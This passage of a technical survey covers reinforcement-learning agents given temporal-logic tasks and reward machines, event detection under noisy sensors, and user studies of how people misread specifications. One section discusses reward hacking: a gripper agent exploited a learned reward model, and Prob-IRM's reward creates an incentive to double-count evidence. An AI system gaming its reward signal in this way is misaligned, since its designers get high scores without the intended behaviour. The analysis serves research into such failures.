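In training, the agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a random sequence and −1 if a formula it must keep false becomes true. The sequences start easy and get harder, but never have more than two subgoals.

### How well it works

The researchers tested StructLTL in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot drives between eight circular zones in four colours, and all green zones disappear as soon as it enters a purple one. In the second, a robot carries crates and vases around a warehouse. The baselines were LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, a 2025 method that pursues one subgoal at a time and filters out the parts of the observation irrelevant to it. The filter does not work in the warehouse, so GenZ-LTL ran without it there.

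The table gives success rates, averaged over ten training runs, on tasks that can be finished. In the "purple trap" tasks, a purple zone counts as progress, but entering one too early makes the task impossible.

| Method | Zones, five other tasks | Zones, three purple-trap tasks | Warehouse, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 33% | 41% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 55% | 75% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 85% | 77% |
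| StructLTL | 96% | 93% | 93% |

GenZ-LTL matched StructLTL on the five zone tasks without a purple trap and finished sooner, which the researchers attribute to its filter. It did badly on the purple-trap tasks, as one would expect of a method that ignores later subgoals. In a separate test, the robot had to visit red, yellow and green in that order, without touching red between yellow and green, and visit purple at some point. StructLTL succeeded in 81% of runs, DeepLTL in 47% and GenZ-LTL in 13%.

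StructLTL's formulas helped most with new combinations of propositions. In one experiment, the agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions and then had to make three true at once. For "hold a crate and a vase in region A", StructLTL succeeded 97% of the time and DeepLTL 78%. When the agent also had to put both objects down there, the rates were 96% and 4%. On a warehouse task of visiting three places in order, however, StructLTL succeeded in 80% of runs, against 88% for DeepLTL and 93% for GenZ-LTL.

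### Automata too large to search

DeepLTL and StructLTL build the whole automaton and list its paths before the agent takes a step. The number of paths can grow very quickly with the number of states. If every state connects to every other, an automaton with ten states has about a million paths from a given start, even counting only those that never repeat a state.

Abate and colleagues avoid the search with SemLTL, which uses a newer translation from LTL to LDBAs. The translation labels each state with formulas that describe what remains to be done. One is the progressed task formula, as in LTL2Action. For recurring goals such as G F green, a second formula tracks the current round. It starts as F green, and each time it becomes true, the automaton accepts and the formula resets. The agent can compute each label from the previous one, so it builds only the states it visits.

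SemLTL then calculates features from these formulas instead of leaving a network to learn their meaning. One feature, "trueness", is the probability that a formula holds if a coin toss decides whether each temporal part is true. F red ∧ F G yellow has two parts that must both hold, so its trueness is 1/4. After the agent reaches red, only F G yellow remains and trueness rises to 1/2, which marks reaching red as progress. This is a rough measure, since F red ∧ G ¬red also has trueness 1/4 although nothing can satisfy it. A second set of features estimates which propositions will matter after the next one. Without these features, the agent succeeded in only 50% of runs on a version of the locked-room problem with one-way conveyor belts.

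The tests used a 7-by-7 grid of letters and a harder version of the zones with eight colours. "Time-out" in the table means a method had not chosen its first action after ten minutes.

| Tasks | Average automaton size | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, standard tasks | 9 states | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Letters, different letters to avoid at each stage | 233 states | 57% | time-out | 99% |
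| Letters, one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 states | 12% | time-out | 91% |
| Zones, standard tasks | 9 states | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| Zones, different colours to avoid at each stage | 83 states | 66% | 98% | 93% |
| Zones, one colour to avoid throughout | 1,162 states | 39% | time-out | 79% |

On the largest automata, SemLTL built about seven states per run. On the tasks in the table, DeepLTL was as good or slightly better wherever it could finish its search, as expected, since it plans with the complete automaton. On endless tasks, SemLTL reached accepting states more often on average in every family where both methods finished. DeepLTL also timed out on a family of endless tasks whose automata averaged 38 states but had about 200 transitions, so the number of states is not the only obstacle. StructLTL uses the same search and probably has the same problem, but nobody has published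 a direct comparison with SemLTL.

### Where success falls as formulas grow

Some decline in success rate is unavoidable on longer tasks, even for a policy that interprets the formula perfectly. If it completes each subgoal 97% of the time, it will complete twelve in a row only about 69% of the time. StructLTL's success rate fell as the number of subgoals rose to twelve, six times the maximum in training, but it stayed above the baselines'.

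In *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) tested longer sequences separately from larger numbers of conditions joined by "and". Their method, LOTUS, encodes the progressed formula as a graph, as LTL2Action does. It trains the encoder directly on the rewards, and also trains it to give similar encodings to formulas that lead to similar rewards and successor formulas. The table shows average returns, where 1 is the best possible and failures count as negative.

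| Tasks | Method | As in training | Longer sequences | More conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, with letters to avoid | LOTUS | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| | LTL2Action | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Letters, ordered goals only | LOTUS | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| | LTL2Action | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Zones, with colours to avoid | LOTUS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| | LTL2Action | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

Extra conditions hurt both methods far more than extra length when tasks included things to avoid, but length hurt more when tasks had only ordered goals. LOTUS has the higher average in nearly every cell of the table, but its difference from LTL2Action was statistically significant in only three of the eleven comparisons that Zhang and colleagues ran across all the letter and zone tests.

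The baseline results also call for caution. Zhang and colleagues report a return of about −0.08 for DeepLTL on letter tasks with letters to avoid, even at the difficulty used in training, while Abate and colleagues measured a 98% success rate for it on the standard letter tasks. The tasks are not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups trained DeepLTL differently.

### Choosing tasks and environments together

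In the letter grid, every letter is always present, so the agent can complete most random tasks. In environments without this guarantee, a random task is often impossible. For example, an agent can't open a red door on a map without doors. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using reward machines as tasks in small grid worlds of up to six rooms. When they sampled tasks and environments independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. An agent trained on these pairs learned to solve almost nothing.

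The ATLAS method chooses tasks and maps together. For each task-map pair, it estimates the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best return seen so far and the return the agent currently expects. The estimated regret is zero for impossible pairs, because the agent has never earned any return on them, and for pairs the agent has mastered. ATLAS keeps the pairs with high regret for further training. One version also makes new pairs by editing the stored ones, for example by moving an object, adding a room or adding a state to the reward machine.

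Over time, nearly all the stored pairs became solvable, and they grew harder. On 150 hand-designed test problems, agents trained with ATLAS far outperformed those trained on random pairs. Some problems required keeping a door locked, or picking up a key that the task did not mention. A version that started with one room, one object and one transition did about as well as the others, so editing alone could produce hard problems.

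When the researchers let tasks mention only objects on the map, 83.4% of random pairs of tasks and maps were solvable, and random training matched ATLAS by solving about 92% of the test problems. ATLAS's advantage therefore comes mainly from avoiding impossible tasks. Complex specifications were still difficult with ATLAS. Training on reward machines with several alternative routes to the goal, instead of a single sequence, lowered the solve rate on the test problems by about 35%.

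### What "zero-shot" covers

In these experiments, a new task is a new combination of propositions that the agent already knows. StructLTL learns one vector per proposition, so it has no vector for "tea" if that proposition did not occur in training. Cloete and colleagues began to address this limitation in 2026 with propositions that take parameters. ARM-FM instead conditions its policy on language embeddings.

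The environment is also familiar, in that the positions of zones, letters and crates change from run to run but the robot, its sensors and the effects of its actions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated robot hand on objects it had not trained with. LOTUS opened familiar toilet lids in 89% of attempts and new ones in 73%. With dispensers, success fell from 81% to 34%. The instructions were the same for new and familiar objects, so the drop came from handling the objects, not from reading the formula.

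A success rate is an average over test tasks and does not guarantee success on a new formula. It also counts running out of time and entering a forbidden zone as the same failure, although a user may care much more about the second. The value function can identify some unpromising tasks in advance, but it is a learned estimate and can be wrong.

All of these agents also receive correct labels from the simulator. The StructLTL paper lists this as a limitation and suggests learning the labelling function from sensor data or using a pre-trained model to detect events.

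## Detecting the events a specification refers to, 2021–2026

In most of the experiments so far, the labelling function read events directly from the simulator's internal state, so it never made a mistake. A physical robot has to work out from cameras and other sensors whether it has picked up the coffee, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the coffee detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps. In $u_0$, one false alarm moves the machine to $u_1$, and no transition leads back. The chance of at least one false alarm within 100 steps is

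$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and within 500 steps it is above 99%. The robot can then earn its reward without any coffee, as in the earlier example of the empty coffee machine. A false alarm from the decoration detector moves the machine to *failed* and ends a run in which nothing broke. Missed detections add up more slowly, because the detector can miss the coffee only at steps where the robot is picking some up.

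An accurate sensor can still be wrong about a third of the time when it fires. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 cells in the office have a coffee machine. A robot that visited every cell once could expect 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones, so an alarm has only a 65% chance of being correct.

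### Where robots get their events

In *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020), Camacho, Varley and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack two red blocks and to sort three coloured blocks into a container. They wrote the event detectors by hand. In the sorting task, 15 yes-or-no features recorded which block the gripper held and which blocks were on the table or in each part of the container. They suggest that simple hardware signals, such as how far the gripper is open or whether air is flowing through a suction cup, could supply such features on a real robot. In 2021, DeFazio and Zhang applied reward machines to four-legged walking, where contact sensors can similarly detect the events because a gait is an order in which the feet touch the ground.

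An agent given only camera images could not learn when to pick up and put down blocks, even in the stacking task. The same type of neural network easily learned to classify the images by machine state, so the difficulty was in learning the stages and the actions at the same time. An agent given both the machine state and shaping rewards reached an acceptable success rate after about 200 training updates, compared with 1,500 for an agent given only the shaping rewards.

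The design also limits the effect of detection errors, although Camacho and colleagues did not test this. Their machine state is the current set of features, which the detectors compute from each observation, so a wrong state lasts only until the next correct reading. This works because the blocks show how much of the task is done. In the coffee task, it would work only if the robot could see whether it was carrying a cup.

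### Three ways to track an uncertain machine state

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three methods for agents whose detectors make mistakes:

- Trusting each label: the agent treats the detector's best guess as fact and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent updating: the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state, and updates it from each new detector output separately.
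- Whole-history prediction: a model, usually a recurrent neural network, estimates the belief from everything the agent has observed so far.

Independent updating uses the rule

$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma \,:\, \delta_u(u',\sigma) = u} b_{t-1}(u')\; p_t(\sigma)$$

where $b_t(u)$ is the belief in machine state $u$ after step $t$ and $p_t(\sigma)$ is the probability the detector gives to the set of propositions σ. In words, the rule adds up the probabilities of all the ways the machine could have arrived in $u$.

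The rule goes wrong when the agent observes the same thing repeatedly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. At one cell, the detector gives a 30% chance of gold. Under the rule, the belief that the robot has gold is $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs there, so it rises from 0.3 after one dig to 0.97 after ten. The belief should stay at 0.3 however often the robot digs, because a single cell either has gold or does not. The formula would be right for digs at different cells, each with its own 30% chance. On a small grid, the agent can avoid this error by updating its belief only on the first dig at each cell. In a continuous environment, it never returns to exactly the same state, and the detector's errors in similar states may still be correlated.

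The rule also cannot correct an earlier mistake. Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.5 to having coffee, then sees that its cup has been empty all along. The probability should drop to 0, but it stays at 0.5 or higher because no transition leads from $u_1$ back to $u_0$. Li and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to prove that independent updating is wrong in some partially observable environments, even with an ideal detector. Trusting each label has the same limitation, while whole-history prediction can in principle be exactly right.

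The experiments included the gold-mining task and two tasks on image-based grids. In one, an agent drives past a traffic light to collect a package and return home. In the other, it has to make sure three kitchen chores are done before leaving the house. The table shows what the trained agents did.

| Task | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Whole-history prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
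| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite nearby and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

The driving agent's camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the traffic light when it reverses through the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the detector's best guess is always "no violation". An agent that relies on this guess has no record that it may have run a red light.

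In the kitchen task, each chore has a one in three chance of being done at the start, but the agent can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside as a new one in three chance that the chore is done. After ten steps, the agent's belief that a given chore is done has risen to 0.98, so it sees no reason to enter. Trusting the best guess for each label works here only because that guess happens to be "not done", which sends the agent into the kitchen.

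In a fourth task, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods learned good policies. The detector was least certain at the edge of the zone that counted as touching, and the car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. Across all four tasks, agents using whole-history prediction learned about as fast and performed about as well as an agent given the true labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress.

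These results depended on a lot of correct information. For each of the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true events and machine states, and the policies also learned from true rewards. A network that predicts the states of one machine is of no use for a different machine, so each new task needs new labelled data. Detectors for single events are easier to reuse. In the traffic-light task, GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, was nearly as good as the purpose-trained detector when Li and colleagues combined it with either of the simpler methods. (RM-VLM also uses such models as detectors.)

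### Learning a machine from noisy traces

The methods for learning reward machines described earlier search for a machine that fits every trace, so a single false detection can make the learned machine wrong. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which can leave unlikely traces unexplained. In 2026, Parać and colleagues extended it to neural-network policies and continuous environments.

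Prob-IRM first turns each sensor reading into a probability, as in the 65% example. It then creates ten ordinary traces from each noisy one by random sampling, so an event with probability 0.8 appears in about eight of them. Suppose a successful run has a coffee reading with probability 0.8, followed by a certain arrival at the office. About eight of the ten traces will be "coffee, office" and two will be just "office". Prob-IRM merges identical traces and adds up their weights. It then uses inductive logic programming to find the machine that minimises

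$$\text{size of the rules} + \text{total weight of the traces it fails to explain}$$

Other runs will show that going to the office without coffee does not complete the task. The learner can then ignore the two "office" traces for a penalty of 2, whereas ignoring the "coffee, office" traces would add a penalty of 8.

The actual weights include two corrections. First, Prob-IRM gives more weight to the rarer outcome, because an untrained agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee. Without this correction, the first machine it learned on the coffee task covered only the decorations. Second, an agent that has found a good route tends to repeat it, so Prob-IRM also generates examples from its current machine, at a quarter of the usual weight. These examples help preserve what Prob-IRM learned from earlier, more varied runs.

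Because a single contradictory trace is weak evidence when labels are noisy, Prob-IRM uses its average error over runs to decide when to search for a new machine. The error for each run is −log $p$, where $p$ is the probability that its belief at the end of the run gave to the actual outcome (success, failure or unfinished). Prob-IRM starts a search when the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to $p$ typically being below about 55%. It adopts the new machine only if that machine scores better on the examples, and then trains a new policy from scratch.

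Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with an agent that had a correct handwritten machine and with recurrent PPO, which has an LSTM memory but no machine. Depending on the test, a noisy sensor was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the times it fired. For an event as rare as coffee in the example, the 80% setting corresponds to only about one false alarm every 200 steps.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO |
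|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Matched the handwritten machine | Never solved it reliably |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Matched the handwritten machine | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D | Solved it at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Failed |
| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | Close to the handwritten machine | Much slower |
| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | Matched the handwritten machine | Slower, but solved it |
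| Touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | Solved it at every noise level | Made no progress |

Prob-IRM usually took longer to converge than the agent with the handwritten machine, because it had to learn its own. An earlier learner by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which assumes correct labels, did well on most of the tasks without noise but much worse when noise was added.

In these tests, only the sensors for a task's first event were noisy (both coffee and mail in the second task). When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy in the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. With the handwritten machine, false alarms at the coffee and office sensors slowly raised the estimated probability that the task was done, which could end a run too early. This estimate rose more slowly with the machine that Prob-IRM learned. A machine that describes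 the task perfectly is therefore not always the best one to use with an unreliable detector.

With 80% sensors, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and very badly with five. The chance of an error-free successful trace falls exponentially with the number of events, and without enough of these traces the learner cannot recover the right machine.

Prob-IRM also treats each reading as independent when it updates its beliefs. If the robot stays at a coffee machine for three readings, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this made little difference in their experiments.

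### Training the detector

A detector can also be learned. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train one on recorded runs with correct labels at every step. A person can then write any reward machine over the same propositions, and the agent learns the task from rewards it calculates with its own detector.

The recordings also provide shaping rewards. For each proposition and its negation, a network learns to estimate how close the agent is to making it true. The agent combines these estimates by taking the larger one for "or" and the smaller one for "and". If $V_\varphi(s)$ is the combined estimate for the condition φ on a transition to machine state $u'$ with reward $r$, the value of being in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$ is approximately

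$$\max_{(\varphi,\, r,\, u')} \; V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big)$$

where $v(u')$ is a rough value for the rest of the task, calculated from the machine alone. The rule for "and" tends to be too optimistic. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is one step from "red" and one step from "triangle", but the nearest red triangle may be ten steps away. At γ = 0.9 the estimate is 0.9 when it should be about 0.35. Since the shaping is potential-based, such errors can slow learning but do not change which policy is best.

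The first test environment was a grid of coloured shapes, with 5,000 recorded runs of random movement. The second was a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes, with 350 runs that the researchers recorded by steering the gripper themselves. The table gives average returns, measured with the true labels. The "whole-task model" is a baseline that learned to predict each task's rewards directly from the same recordings, without separate detectors.

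| Task | Best recorded run | Full method | Without shaping | Whole-task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three shapes in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box for as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

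The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recorded run involved more than one box. Separate detectors generalised much better, probably because the recordings contain many examples of the individual events but few or no successful runs of a whole task. Shaping determined whether the agent learned the gripper tasks, because random movement almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box.

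A handwritten program in the simulator labelled the roughly 500,000 steps recorded for the grid, but on a physical robot people might have to label the steps. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) avoids labelling individual steps. Its agent receives images, a formula and a final reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure, and learns the detector and the policy together.

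The detector outputs a probability for each proposition, and the automaton for the formula turns these into a predicted reward at each step. All the calculations are differentiable, so the difference between the predicted and actual rewards can train the detector. For example, if a run fails on "reach the egg, then the door, and never touch lava", at least one image in it must show the agent on lava. The rewards for one formula often fit several ways of naming what the images show. If the task is to reach either the egg or the apple, swapping the two names doesn't change the predicted rewards. Pannacci and colleagues train on 10,000 formulas, so a wrong name that fits the rewards for one formula will usually conflict with those for another. Their method assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step.

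The table shows average returns in a Minecraft-like grid and in a continuous world of coloured zones. LTL2Action is the agent with true labels. The method by Kuo and colleagues (2020) was the only earlier one to learn many formulas without labels.

| Tasks | Learned detector | True labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered goals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
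| Grid, with one item to avoid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Zones, ordered goals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Zones, more sequences than in training | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Zones, with one colour to avoid | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

In the last row, even the agent with true labels failed, while the learned detector was over 95% accurate, so detection was not the main problem. On ordered goals in the zones, the detector was also a little over 95% accurate, and the agent almost always succeeded. The hard cases in this world are at the edges of the zones, and an agent can avoid them by driving further in, like the car with the pillars. Independent errors on 5% of steps would soon have made the task state wrong. A detector's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often the machine will be in the wrong state.

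In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) learn both the reward machine and the events that trigger its transitions from visual demonstrations of a robot handling objects. Their method doesn't need people to list the propositions in advance, but someone who wants to check the machine has to work out what each learned event means.

### Can an agent earn reward by fooling its detector?

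This depends on where the reward comes from during training.

| Method | What people supply | Source of the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-history prediction | A reward machine, and true events and machine states for 2,000 episodes | True events |
| Prob-IRM | A list of events, sensors with known error rates, and the correct outcome of every run | The agent's belief about the machine state |
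| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | A reward machine for each task, and recorded runs with correct labels | The agent's own detector |
| Pannacci and colleagues' method | Formulas, and the correct outcome of every run | True outcomes |

When rewards depend on true events or outcomes, an agent gains nothing in training by causing a false detection, though it can still mislead itself, as the gold-mining robot did. Such rewards require someone or something to judge every run correctly. In Pannacci and colleagues' simulations, a program judges the runs using the true labelling function, which the agent can never access.

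An agent that calculates its own reward can earn reward from false detections. The clearest evidence comes from the gripper experiments, where the agent trained on the whole-task model's rewards scored highly by that model's measure but almost zero by the true one, because it had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. Ground-Compose-Reinforce itself earned high true returns on the grid, so false detections cannot have done it much harm there. Li and colleagues nevertheless list reward hacking as a risk, because a formal language removes ambiguity from the structure of a task but not from its propositions.

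Prob-IRM creates a similar incentive because its reward for finishing is the increase in the belief that the task is done. If the office sensor is reliable, a robot that goes to the office after one coffee reading earns about 0.65, while one that waits for three readings earns about 0.96, minus a small amount for the delay. The extra reward comes from counting the same evidence three times. Parac and colleagues do not report any agent that learned to exploit this.

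## How well people write and read formal specifications, 2022–2025

A perfect detector does not help if the formula is wrong. Supporters of formal specifications often say that people can read them and catch such mistakes. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that make this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

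### Translating between English and logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. The project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Researchers ran four rounds of surveys. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, and the researchers kept the questions that led to the most revealing mistakes. Three more groups then translated short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

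| Group | Errors, LTL into English | Errors, English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on the same course a year later | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with some experience of LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing specifications was harder than reading them, and designers have to write them. Ambiguous English caused some of the errors. Of the roughly 134 wrong formulas that the 57 students wrote, 18 were correct for a reading of the sentence that the researchers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can imply that blue is off now.

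People often misread "until". The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point, but about half of the 57 students thought φ could stay true forever instead. Under that interpretation, a robot could satisfy ¬decoration U office without ever reaching the office, for example by never moving.

The most common writing error involved "always", usually a missing one. It occurred in 47 of the 57 students' wrong formulas, and every writing question drew at least one such answer in each round. In one question, Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that whenever red is on, blue is on at the same step or a later one. The correct formula is G (red → F blue), where → means "if … then". Without "always" it becomes red → F blue. Here is a trace that separates the two:

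| Step | Lights on | Is red → F blue true at this step? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Yes, because red is off |
| 1 | red | No, because blue never comes on |
| 2 and later | none | Yes, because red is off |

The correct formula requires a "yes" at every step, so it rejects this trace. The wrong formula applies only to step 0, so it accepts it. Suppose "red" means that someone has ordered coffee and "blue" means that the robot has delivered it. If nobody has placed an order when the run starts, the wrong formula is already true, so the robot collects its reward at once and can ignore every later order.

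### Mistakes about runs that end

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included LTL over finite traces, which compiles into reward machines. The first three groups in the table answered questions about both finite and infinite traces, and the two US groups answered questions about infinite traces only.

| Group | People | Reading errors | Writing errors |
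|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logic | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| US students before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| US students on the same course, after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium attendees also had no refresher and only 15 minutes at first, whereas the UK students had just attended lectures and done an exercise on LTL.

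Even so, some of the experts' mistakes were serious. For "red is on exactly once", four attendees wrote F (red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it allows red to have been on any number of times before. An agent given this formula could press a button ten times when the designer wanted one press. A correct version for infinite traces is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Each attendee received two of the five writing questions at random, so only about ten of them would have seen this one.

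Finite traces are another source of error. On an infinite trace, G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red)) means that whenever red is on, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the one after. On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. Each time red is on, it must be on again two steps later, which is impossible to sustain on a finite trace, so a finite trace satisfies the formula only if red is never on. Seven people missed this when they described the formula. If "red" meant "the robot is at A", a designer who used this formula to require regular visits to A would instead forbid the robot from ever being there.

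The same formula can also mean different things on infinite and finite traces. F G green means "from some point on, always green" on an infinite trace, but only "green at the last step" on a finite one. A designer who moves the same formula from a tool that uses infinite traces to one that uses finite traces, or the reverse, can therefore change the task.

Greenman and colleagues used their list of mistakes to build the LTL Tutor, an interactive training program presented in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026).

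### Judging whether a specification is safe

A reader may understand every operator in a formula and still miss a bad run that it allows. Siu and colleagues tested for this with 62 adults, some of them volunteers from the general public and others from formal methods research groups. Each person judged 30 positions in a grid version of capture the flag, where the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. This is a two-stage reach-avoid task, much like the coffee delivery.

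Each position came with a specification for blue's moves, written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to LTL. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid (every plan that met them won), so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Accepting a faulty specification is the worse mistake if the check is for safety.

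Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. With the faulty coffee formula F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬decoration, for example, a reader might imagine the robot fetching coffee and then going to the office, which satisfies the formula and completes the task. To find the fault, the reader has to notice that the formula also allows the robot to go to the office first.

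Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their errors. People who knew more about formal methods did better, although the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

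In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method, but accuracy was still not high.

Siu and colleagues propose showing readers example runs next to the specification, or asking them to pick the valid one from several. Examples may help, because in the later study by Greenman and colleagues, deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula was the easiest task for every group. The UK students made errors on only 2% to 3% of these questions. But examples can help only if they include the runs that go wrong, and a person or program has to find those runs.

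### Errors in hand-tuned rewards

Numerical rewards are the usual alternative, and experts make many mistakes with them too. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the researchers behind eight papers on self-driving described how they had designed their rewards, and all of them had used trial and error.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning spend an hour designing rewards for an agent. Its environment was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty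 or not. They could train agents to test their choices.

A reward of 1 for "not hungry" and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that people ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy is then to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it earns 0.3 per step for the nine steps there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating and −1 per step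 for the nine steps back. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step.

Participants tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

These results do not show that logic is safer, because the error rates can't be compared directly. The 53% is a share of people who each had an hour and could test their work, while the LTL error rates are shares of answers to short questions, given without any tools. The task behind the drinking policy needs no memory, so a reward machine for it would have had one state and the same four numbers, and would not have prevented that policy.

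### Goals compared with rewards

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) directly compared goals and rewards as ways to specify objectives, using participants most of whom had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a video of a behaviour, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and then had to specify an objective that would produce it. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

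| Version | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |

People were no more likely to get goals right, although in the main study they specified goals in 45% less time, reported less effort and strongly preferred them. The groups were too small to show which method is more accurate.

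People typically erred by listing facts from the middle of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. They were describing a sequence of events, but the form only accepted a final state. A reward machine can represent intermediate steps, as can a formula like F (holding ∧ F delivered). Some of the wrong goals might therefore have been correct as temporal specifications, but Rani and colleagues did not test this. They suggest comparing goals and rewards with reward machines in future work.

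A separate group of 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given objective. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, far above the 45% in the capture-the-flag study. However, they only had to compare three runs, not consider every run the objective allowed.

### No user study of reward machines

No published user study appears to have tested reward machines themselves. The studies above test formulas, lists of facts and tables of numbers. The decision trees in the capture-the-flag study are the closest thing to an automaton diagram, but they have no states or loops.

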